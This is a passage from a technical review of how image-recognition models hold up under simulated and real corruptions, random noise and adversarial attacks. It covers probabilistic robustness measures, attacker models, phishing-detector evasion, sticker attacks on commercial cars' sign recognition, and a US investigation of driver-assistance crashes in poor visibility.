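In most cases, a user would still have been better off without the adversarial training. Among the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models, which the researchers could compare with the original network, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. The training had reduced general accuracy too much. Two of the ℓ∞-trained versions classified 62.4% and 47.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 76% for the original. They lost less accuracy than expected from frame to frame, but they had much less to begin with.

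Some simpler training methods did better on YTBB-Robust. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images scored 6.3 points higher than the ordinary network on the benchmark's single frames, and its effective robustness was 5.4 points. This may be because online video is also compressed. The gain didn't carry over consistently to the other natural tests.

### Street scenes in real weather

These test sets were not collected to represent bad weather, so they can't show whether simulated fog predicts real fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in and around Germany. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes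 images altered by the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, then on ACDC's real photographs of night, rain, snow and fog.

They scored each model by its mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover, computed for each category and then averaged. They then correlated the scores on simulated and real data across models.

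| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Each model's score on its worst corruption matched the real results slightly better than its average score did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real conditions and that researchers don't need to photograph those conditions.

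The individual rows don't support so strong a conclusion. Simulated snow predicted performance on real snow well, although the two look quite different to a person. Simulated fog was a poor predictor of performance on real fog, and simulated frost was a better one. The weak result for night is less surprising, since changing the brightness of a daytime picture doesn't add headlights, street lamps or glare. Brightness scores would be almost no help to a developer choosing a model for night driving.

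The overall figure of 0.759 also doesn't separate robustness from general quality. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, reports that segmentation models that do better on clean images also tend to do better on corrupted ones. If clean performance correlated at 0.8 with both the simulated and the real scores, those two would correlate at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) even with no other connection between them.

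### Driving videos

The newest evidence comes from *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark for models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. One part has simulated corruptions, including rain, snow, night and fog on driving clips. The other has 572 real driving videos, nearly all from those same four conditions. *GRAPE-Bench* tests 23 models on both parts and gives enough detail to check whether performance on the simulated corruptions predicts performance on the real videos.

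MiniCPM-V 4.5 and Cosmos-Reason2, which both have 8 billion parameters, swapped places in all four conditions. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Condition | MiniCPM, simulated | Cosmos, simulated | MiniCPM, real | Cosmos, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 64.3 | 60.8 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| Snow | 62.5 | 58.8 | 67.6 | 71.9 |
| Night | 65.3 | 63.1 | 69.3 | 74.3 |
| Fog | 63.3 | 62.7 | 74.3 | 86.3 |

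The two models scored almost the same in simulated fog, but Cosmos scored 12 points higher in real fog. The ranking of two larger models also reversed. Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) scored 3.4 to 7.0 points higher than the 32-billion-parameter version of Cosmos in the simulated conditions, but 5.2 to 7.4 points lower in the real ones.

The simulated weather may not explain the reversals, because the two parts of the benchmark also use different scenes and questions. MiniCPM already led Cosmos on the clean versions of the simulated clips, 71.3% to 69.4%, and Cosmos may have been better at the scenes and questions in the real part. He and colleagues attribute the reversals to a broader shift in the data.

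A calculation from the published scores of all 23 models gives a correlation of 0.86 between accuracy in simulated driving weather and accuracy in the real driving videos. The correlation between clean and real accuracy is slightly higher, at 0.89. Clean and simulated accuracy have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, so for choosing among these models, testing in simulated weather added almost no information beyond the clean scores.

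### Do the studies conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from whether a study controls for clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues control for it and find weak correlations on most of their natural tests, while Agnihotri and colleagues do not and find a strong one. Results on the driving videos suggest that both findings can be true of the same models. In an earlier study of online video, Gu and colleagues found correlations of about 0.95 between video robustness and accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 after accounting for clean accuracy and using more carefully checked videos.

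But general quality probably doesn't fully explain the street-scene results, because the correlation was weaker for fog than for snow, and general quality alone should have made the two about equal. Simulated snow seems to test something that matters in real snow, while simulated fog leaves out much of what makes the real weather difficult. A plausible reason is that the simulated fog doesn't account for distance, but Agnihotri and colleagues didn't test this.

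The small number of models also makes these correlations uncertain. The street-scene study lists 26 combinations of design and image-processing network for Cityscapes. If these were 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.349 would be compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.65, and 0.867 would be compatible with 0.72 to 0.94. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related, including six sizes of a single design. The difference between snow and fog is probably real, but the exact figures could easily change with another set of models.

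Finally, these correlations measure how models compare with one another, not how many errors to expect. All 23 models scored higher on the real driving footage than on the simulated footage, by almost nine points on average, presumably because the scenes and questions were different. On ImageNetV2, clean accuracy predicts the order of the standard models almost perfectly, but every one of them scores lower than on the original test.

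### Using a simulated score

A developer can reasonably use simulated corruptions to reject a model that does much worse than its rivals. A small lead is a weak reason to prefer one model to another, especially when they come from different developers. Gemma's lead over the larger Cosmos averaged almost six points on simulated corruptions but did not hold on real footage. Before crediting a model with robustness, the developer should check whether its clean accuracy explains its score on the simulated corruptions.

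Simulation is better suited to measuring how a particular change affects a particular model. Because the clean and corrupted clips show the same scene with the same question, any difference in accuracy comes from the corruption. Real footage rarely allows this comparison. In He and colleagues' tests, partly obscured glass lowered the models' accuracy by 20.1 points on average and was the most damaging of the 12 corruptions for every model. A developer who sees a loss that large has good reason to collect real pictures through dirty glass.

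Simulated clips can also help in training. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on them raised its accuracy on the real driving videos from 76.7% to 81.1%, although some of that gain may come from practice with the type of question. But a simulated score becomes less informative once a developer trains on the same simulation. He and colleagues fine-tuned the model at several learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model. After two passes through the data, the runs with the highest and lowest rates had almost the same accuracy on held-out simulated clips, 87.4% and 87.3%. On the real videos, the highest-rate run scored 75.0%, which was worse than the model before fine-tuning, while the lowest-rate run scored 81.8%.

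## Can a test measure something between the average and the worst case?

Corruption tests average a model's results over many changes and test images, which can hide an image that the model gets wrong half the time. Attacks report only the worst change, so they don't show how common harmful changes are. Many users need a measure in between. For example, a car's camera will pick up random sensor noise, and the manufacturer may accept an error on one noisy frame in a million but not on one in a hundred.

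### Tolerances and tails

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring how common harmful perturbations are instead of asking only whether one exists. The probabilistic robustness of a classifier f on an image x with correct label y is

PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y ),

where δ is a random draw from a stated distribution. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a guide to the field, instead uses the probability that the answer stays the same. Under that definition, a model that is consistently wrong about an image scores 100% on it.

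Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, added a tolerance, ρ. An image passes if PR(x), the probability that the model is right after a random change to the image, is at least 1 − ρ. The model's score is the share of images that pass. Suppose a model is tested on four images, each with 100 equally likely changes, and is right on 100 changes for the first image, 99 for the second, 95 for the third and 80 for the fourth. Its average probabilistic robustness is 93.5%. All four images pass at a tolerance of 20%, three at 5%, two at 1%, and only one at zero. The zero-tolerance score of 25% is the ordinary robust accuracy for this list of changes.

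These scores count errors but don't measure how bad they are. Conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, is the mean loss over the worst few per cent of perturbations. If the photograph with five errors has a loss of 0.1 on each of the 95 harmless changes, 2 on each of four harmful ones and 7 on the last, its average loss is 0.245 and its worst is 7. Its conditional value-at-risk at 5% is the mean of the five highest losses, which is 3. If the worst loss rose from 7 to 20, the photograph's probabilistic robustness would still be 95%, but its conditional value-at-risk would rise to 5.6. Robey and colleagues also use this measure in training, because gradient descent can reduce it gradually, while a count of passes and failures changes only in jumps.

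Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, instead use an adjustable score. They raise each loss to a power q, average the results and take the q-th root. At q = 1 the score is the ordinary average, and as q grows it approaches the maximum loss. For the photograph with five errors, the score is 0.245 at q = 1, about 4.4 at q = 10 and about 6.7 at q = 100.

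The scale was applied to CIFAR-10 networks, using random perturbations of up to 0.03 per colour value, where colour values range from 0 to 1. Lower figures are better.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| PGD adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

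The standard network beats the adversarially trained one on average but is behind by q = 10. The noise-trained network is still ahead at q = 10 but falls behind by q = 100. Which network is most robust therefore depends on how heavily the user weighs rare bad cases, and a tester couldn't tell from the first and last columns alone where the order changes.

Robey and colleagues reasonably object that q is hard to choose, because no value of q corresponds to a particular failure rate. An engineer can write "no more than 1% of perturbations may cause an error" into a specification, but would struggle to justify q = 10.

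### Why tolerating rare failures costs so little accuracy

Robey and colleagues also studied a simplified problem in which the inputs in each of two categories follow a Gaussian distribution and the perturbations are drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball. A linear classifier that must withstand every perturbation loses some accuracy, no matter how many values each input has. If it only has to withstand 99% of them, or any other fixed share below 100%, the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of values per input grows.

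A random change, unlike an attack, moves an image only slightly towards the boundary between the categories. For an image with 3,072 colour values, about 99% of random perturbations within a ball of radius 1 move it less than 0.042 towards the boundary. A classifier whose boundary is at least that far from the image meets the 1% tolerance.

But the same classifier is safe only from attacks up to about 1/24 of the size the ball allows. Because the requirement is weak, meeting it reduces accuracy only slightly.

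### The worst noise instead of the worst image

A tester can also search for the most harmful kind of noise. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trained a small neural network to generate noise that raises a classifier's loss as much as possible on average. The total size of the noise is fixed. The generator does not take the photograph as input and must treat each pixel independently, so it can't tailor a pattern to one image. The method searches for the worst noise distribution, but it scores each distribution by the average loss over random draws.

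For each test image, the researchers then increased the noise until ResNet-50 made a mistake. The median ℓ2 size of the noise at that point was 39.0 for Gaussian noise, 39.1 for uniform noise and 16.2 for the learned noise. A test with Gaussian noise alone would thus have made the network look more than twice as tolerant of noise as it is.

Rusak and colleagues also trained the classifier and the generator against each other. Half of each training batch was clean. The rest had noise from the current generator or from earlier versions of it, so that the classifier would not forget how to handle the earlier noise. Afterwards, even a newly trained generator needed noise with a median size of 95.4 to cause a mistake, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 76.0%.

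The benefit carried over to other corruptions, but little of it came from the search. Accuracy on the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions that are not noise rose from 42.3% to 47.7%, while training on plain Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength raised it to 47.1%. Adversarial training, which searches for the worst case for each image, did much worse on corruptions. A ResNet-50 trained this way got 29.1% on the full benchmark, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary network.

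Training on the worst noise gives only slight protection against an attacker. When an attack could change each colour value by about a quarter of one brightness level, the network trained on learned noise scored 28.6%, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary network and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one.

### How many trials does a small probability need?

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to try random perturbations and count the errors. If the probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. With one failure, the bound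 rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 4.7 million trials.

At 1,000 images per second, three million trials for a single image take 50 minutes, and repeating them for each of 10,000 test images would take almost a year. Even confirming that an image meets a tolerance of 1% takes more than a hundred trials, because a hundred trials without a failure only show that its failure rate is below 3%.

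Estimating the average over a whole test set takes much less computation. According to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019), one random perturbation per image is enough, since the errors in the individual estimates cancel out across thousands of images.

For rare failures on one image, Webb and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which goes back to work on particle physics published in 1951. It needs a measure of how close the model is to an error. They take the highest score of any wrong category minus the score of the correct one, so a negative value means the answer is right. The method then works in rounds:

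1. Draw, for example, 10,000 random perturbations and compute the measure for each.
2. Find the level that the top 10% reach, and discard the other 90%.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back below the level or outside the allowed set.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, where errors begin.

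Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If 30% of the perturbations cause errors after five rounds, the failure probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

How many fewer runs the method needs than plain sampling depends on how rare the failure is. In their main experiment, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 perturbations with 1,000 small steps for each, or ten million runs of the network per round. At these settings, their method takes about 50 million runs to reach a failure probability of one in a million, so plain sampling is better for a tester who only wants to show that failures are rarer than that. Reaching one in a trillion takes their method about 110 million runs, while plain sampling would need three trillion.

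Webb and colleagues checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that the network could violate 172 of the 500 properties other researchers had specified for it. Splitting found violations of all 172. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest, even with ten billion samples, and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

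If no harmful perturbation exists, the level never reaches zero, so the tester has to stop once the estimate falls below a chosen floor. In one experiment the floor was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Even a result below that does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, because the random steps may have missed an isolated group of errors. Webb and colleagues also warn that an attacker may find errors in a region too small for the method to reach. They recommend measuring the distance to the nearest error instead when there is an effective adversary.

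Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, avoid sampling altogether. They start from existing verification methods that enclose the gap between two categories' scores between two linear functions of the input. The distribution of a linear function of random noise is easy to calculate or bound, so the lower function gives a guaranteed minimum for the probability that the correct category stays ahead. By accepting a guarantee of 99.99% instead of 100%, they could certify perturbations up to 78.9% larger on small networks and up to 32.8% larger on large ones. The guarantee is only as tight as the linear functions, and if they follow the network loosely it will understate the true probability. (Randomized smoothing also uses random copies of an image but, as Zhao points out, its aim is to certify a safe distance.)

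### Does adversarial training give this robustness for free?

In *PRBench*, the largest comparison of training methods, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 229 models on seven datasets. They conclude that probabilistic robustness generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, and cautiously suggest that developers may have little practical need for separate methods to improve it. Their main example is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The perturbations in this table are uniform noise with a radius of 0.03, or about eight brightness levels out of 255, and all figures are percentages.

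| Training | Clean accuracy | Probabilistic robustness | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 97.64 | 0.00 |
| With uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 0.00 |
| PGD adversarial | 83.83 | 99.63 | 46.34 |

The adversarially trained network has the higher score in both robustness columns, but the two columns are calculated over different sets of images. AutoAttack accuracy is a percentage of all test images, while probabilistic robustness is an average over only the images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The adversarially trained network misclassifies 16% of clean images, and its probabilistic robustness of 99.63% excludes them.

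Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that a network gets right both with and without noise. Zhang and colleagues do not report this product, so the next table gives it for four noise radii, calculated from their figures.

| Training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| With uniform noise | 93.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
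| PGD adversarial | 83.5 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 |

The standard network is nine points more accurate than the adversarially trained one at a radius of 0.03, but 35 points less accurate at 0.12. The published figures at 0.12, before multiplying by clean accuracy, are 47.07% for the standard network and 94.85% for the adversarially trained one. The products are slightly too low because they leave out images that a network gets wrong when clean but right with noise. Robey and colleagues measured accuracy on all images directly, using their own CIFAR-10 networks and nearly the same small amount of noise, and also found higher accuracy with standard training (91.31%) than with PGD training (84.15%).

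The two papers appear to conflict largely because they count different images. When Robey and colleagues trained a network on conditional value-at-risk, 88.55% of all test images met a 1% tolerance, compared with 82.32% for PGD training. As a share of the images each network classifies correctly when clean, the figures are about 94% and 98%, so PGD training comes out ahead. Zhang and colleagues think it is a mistake to include misclassified images, because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense.

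That is true, but it is a reason to score such an image as zero rather than leave it out. Zhang and colleagues cite another paper's rule that a misclassified image should have zero robustness, and applying that rule gives exactly the products in the table. Their overfitting figures also seem to include the misclassified images. They report that the PGD-trained network's probabilistic robustness is 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images, which would be impossible if the test score were 99.63%.

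So the claim holds for a developer who needs protection against attackers anyway, since adversarial training also makes the model resistant to random noise. A developer with no attacker to worry about loses 11 points of clean accuracy, spends ten times as long training on each pass through the data, and gets a model that gives fewer right answers in mild noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the loss of clean accuracy but report it in a separate column.

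The evidence for adversarial training is stronger under strong noise, though not decisive. A network trained with Gaussian noise had a clean accuracy of 93.32% and, by the same multiplication, got 79.6% of images right under uniform noise at 0.12, almost the same as the PGD-trained network's 79.5%. Under Gaussian noise at 0.12, the PGD-trained network got 76.7% right, compared with 65.8% for the network trained with Gaussian noise. The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training also varies by method. KL-PGD, a variant that Zhang and colleagues introduce, had a clean accuracy of 87.55%, got 82.9% right under uniform noise at 0.12, and had an AutoAttack accuracy of 44.77%.

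The benchmark also shows the risk of confusing the two kinds of robustness. A network trained with conditional value-at-risk classified 33.45% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, but none under AutoAttack.

### Training that plays down the extremes

Adversarial training concentrates on the most harmful perturbations, although rare extremes hardly affect probabilistic robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) proposes a variant that puts less emphasis on them. It generates a harmful version of each training image by following the gradient, with random noise added at every step. It then gives the versions with the highest loss slightly less weight in training. These are the results for ResNet-18, in per cent, with probabilistic robustness at two noise scales.

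| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Robustness at 0.1 | Robustness at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.00 | 45.80 | 95.26 | 77.03 |
| CIFAR-10, new method | 82.44 | 32.53 | 95.53 | 80.62 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 54.50 | 22.48 | 89.27 | 46.90 |
| CIFAR-100, new method | 53.54 | 17.50 | 90.77 | 59.78 |

The gain is small at the lower noise scale and substantial at the higher one, especially on CIFAR-100. It remains when the scores are multiplied by clean accuracy, which gives 32.0% for the new method and 25.6% for PGD training on CIFAR-100 at 0.2. However, the new method loses 13 points under attack on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. The gain is evidence that standard adversarial training leaves meaningful room for improvement, at least in heavy noise.

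The reason for the gain is less clear. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir credit the weighting, which they derive from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. But when they removed it, the CIFAR-100 network scored 59.83% at the higher noise scale, as good as its score with the weighting, and the CIFAR-10 network kept about three quarters of its gain. The weighting appeared to help more on a larger network, where it raised the CIFAR-100 score from 63.98% to 67.12%. At the paper's example setting, an image with a loss of 5 gets only half a per cent less weight than one with a loss of zero, so a large effect from the weighting would be surprising. Most of the benefit for ResNet-18 seems to come from how the method generates harmful images.

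Their theory also shows that, with the full theoretical weights and many samples per image, the training signal would become the same as in a simpler method, training on ordinary Gaussian noise. The comparison includes no network trained on Gaussian noise, which is a serious gap given how well noise training did in *PRBench* once misclassified images were counted.

### Who chooses the distribution?

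The main objection to all these measures is that the tester has to assume a distribution of perturbations, and the result can depend heavily on which one. In *PRBench*, at a radius of 0.12, the standard ResNet-18 has a probabilistic robustness of 47.07% under uniform noise, 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise, which has more frequent extreme values than Gaussian noise of the same spread. The PGD-trained network's robustness varies much less, from 94.85% to 91.29%, which is an advantage of adversarial training for a developer who doesn't know what noise to expect.

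These three distributions are also similar, since each disturbs every colour value independently. Fog and dirt on a lens affect whole regions of a picture together, and a high score under pixel noise is little evidence that a model can handle them. The definition allows other perturbations. Rice and colleagues tested random rotations of up to 10 degrees, changes of scale and small crops, and two of the 15 evaluation papers that Zhao lists deal with changes such as rotation and translation. Somebody still has to decide how often each angle occurs. Without an operational profile, the result is the probability of an error under the distribution used in the test. Even a realistic probability needs further work to turn it into a safety figure for a whole system.

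*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses this objection by estimating risk conservatively when the distribution is unknown. In general, a conservative tester considers several plausible distributions and reports the lowest score. For the standard ResNet-18 at 0.12, the tester would report 29.79% instead of 47.07%. Rusak and colleagues' search for the worst noise follows the same principle within a much larger family of distributions.

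The more distributions the tester allows, the lower the score can go. If the tester allows one that puts all its weight on the most harmful perturbation, the result is the worst-case score again. A conservative estimate therefore still depends on a judgement about which distributions are plausible, and for a deployed system that judgement requires evidence about the conditions the system meets.

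## How do deployed systems fail, by accident and under attack?

Deployed systems often fail in ways that neither standard test covers. Attackers whose methods are known mostly make crude, obvious changes rather than searching for tiny ones. In the largest US investigation of a driver-assistance system in poor visibility, the main concern is that the system didn't detect when its camera images had degraded. Evidence on both attacks and accidents is patchy, because successful attacks can go unnoticed and crash reports don't include the miles driven without a crash.

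### Five levels of attacker freedom

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed well over 50 papers on defences against small perturbations. Many of these papers claimed to improve security but rarely discussed a real system at any length. They usually assumed that the attacker is given a randomly chosen image and can change it only within a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face these limits, and sorted attackers by how freely they can choose their input.

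| Level | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can see | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Illegal streaming of a pay-per-view match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
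| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the streaming case, a pirate wants to show a boxing match to people who haven't paid for it, while an automated system looks for copies of the official broadcast. The pirate has to start from that match, but the audience wants the pirate to succeed and will tolerate obvious changes. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and both changes fall far outside any norm ball that image researchers use. A spammer has even more freedom, because spam doesn't have to resemble any original message.

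The most common example in the research literature is a stop sign with subtle changes that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind blows some down. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle change might stay in place longer before anyone notices, but they see this as useful to the attacker but not necessary.

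The MNIST network by Madry and colleagues had withstood many attacks within its norm ball. But an attacker with no knowledge of the network could fool it by drawing a random line across a digit, which took a median of six tries. When the attack changed only background pixels, accuracy fell to zero, although people could still read the digits.

An attacker who can choose the starting image may not need to change it. The attacker can submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this easier. The attacker would need about six images on average against the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in *PRBench*, compared with 19 against the standard one.

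### The case for small-norm tests

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought the total number of possible errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them on other models. The fast gradient sign attack produces only a tiny fraction of all possible images, but nearly every image it produces causes an error on most undefended models.

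Goodfellow suggests choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy.

Of the two ResNet-18s, the adversarially trained one has 11 points lower clean accuracy and 46 points higher robust accuracy, so by this formula it is better only if attackers supply more than about 19% of the inputs. For a different pair of models in Gilmer and colleagues' paper, the break-even point is 7.1%. The formula assumes that attackers stay within the norm ball and that all errors are equally harmful. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even share for the ResNet-18s falls to about 2%.

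Small-norm tests also have uses outside security. A small enough change shouldn't alter the correct label, so testers can check a model on many new images without paying anyone to label them. The researchers who introduced the norm-ball test intended it as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues say this mostly hasn't happened, because the best defences train directly on the kind of perturbation used in the test. Goodfellow still considers the work useful basic research on neural networks, with possible benefits for security later.

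### What is known about real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues described their scenarios as sketches, but Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. The idea for the paper came from a 2022 research seminar that opened with a survey of machine learning practitioners. Attendees from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess, and Apruzzese and colleagues got the impression that practitioners weren't worried by most published attacks. These views are weak evidence about attackers because practitioners may not know about attacks that succeeded.

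The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades. (Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of 100 evasive pages.)

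This sample would probably miss the most successful attacks. It contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, while a skilled attacker would want the detector to pass a page with high confidence, as Biggio and colleagues assumed in their work on PDF files. A phishing page built with gradients might therefore never have reached the experts.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the faster method, but researchers usually measure the effort of an attack by counting queries. Among 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a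 cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

An attacker also has to get past more than the model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer gets little of the feedback that a black-box search needs. A robust accuracy of zero for the bottom layer alone would be a poor measure of how easily spam gets through the whole system.

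Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their title about whether real attackers compute gradients, saying that they "cannot prove it (yet)". Later work has not settled the question. A 2023 conference talk, *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, covered 11 evasion tactics that phishers were using. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of intruders using gradients. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

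Simple tricks still work against deployed detectors, but the evidence doesn't establish that sophisticated attacks are rare. A phishing page that evades the detector and is never reported leaves no record of how its maker designed it.

### Stickers on traffic signs

Researchers can attack commercial products themselves instead of waiting for criminals to do so. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general.

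The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from popular brands, made in 2023 and 2024, and put stickers on traffic signs to hide the signs from the cars' cameras. Carmakers keep their recognition software secret, so the researchers designed the stickers to fool two publicly available detectors and then tried them on the cars. They used the three published hiding attacks that had already been shown to transfer between detectors in the physical world.

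Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs; one car could do both. The researchers tested these five pairs of car and sign with three attacks and two detectors, which gave 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which targeted the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. One of the three attacks, which had a published success rate of 89.8% and had reportedly fooled a commercial car, failed on all four cars in these tests.

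With only three attempts per combination, an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail every attempt about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues doubt that a few more attempts would have changed the results, partly because each drive gives the camera many chances to see the sign. They also had to rebuild all three attacks because the original code wasn't public.

The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions, as all of them took place in afternoon sun on the roof of a car park, at 5 miles per hour. At higher speeds, a car's camera has less time to see a sign, which could make the sign easier to hide. The researchers judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so the results don't show how a car would have driven. They estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but this figure counts every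 car sold by five brands, one of which they didn't test.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think the success rate is low partly because many cars keep signs in memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there.

With this kind of memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the camera every time it could recognise the sign, while one who wants the car to see a fake sign has to succeed only once. If the camera has five independent chances to recognise a sign and an attack works half the time on each, hiding a sign succeeds about 3% of the time and faking one about 97%. The usual measure, which averages over individual camera frames, would give 50% for both.

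Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates (in per cent) of the three hiding attacks to account for memory. The calculation assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, which is a research model, not a commercial one.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 |

RP2 shows why the two measures differ so much. It almost always hid the sign beyond 20 metres, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would recognise and remember it.

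Memory makes fake signs more dangerous. On detectors SIB wasn't designed for, its hiding attack succeeded 12.4% of the time and its fake sign succeeded 64.2% of the time, with memory taken into account. The researchers didn't test fake signs on the four commercial cars, so the low success rate of 6.7% on those cars doesn't show that they resist fake signs.

Memory also can't fully explain the results on the cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks, and the one car the stickers fooled had it. Differences in the cars' recognition software probably matter too, but outsiders can't examine that software.

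### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The best official evidence on accidents in poor visibility comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. Four crashes had been reported with FSD in use when sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility, and one of them killed a pedestrian.

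Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view was impaired. By March 2026, NHTSA investigators had identified nine FSD crashes in reduced visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In some, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

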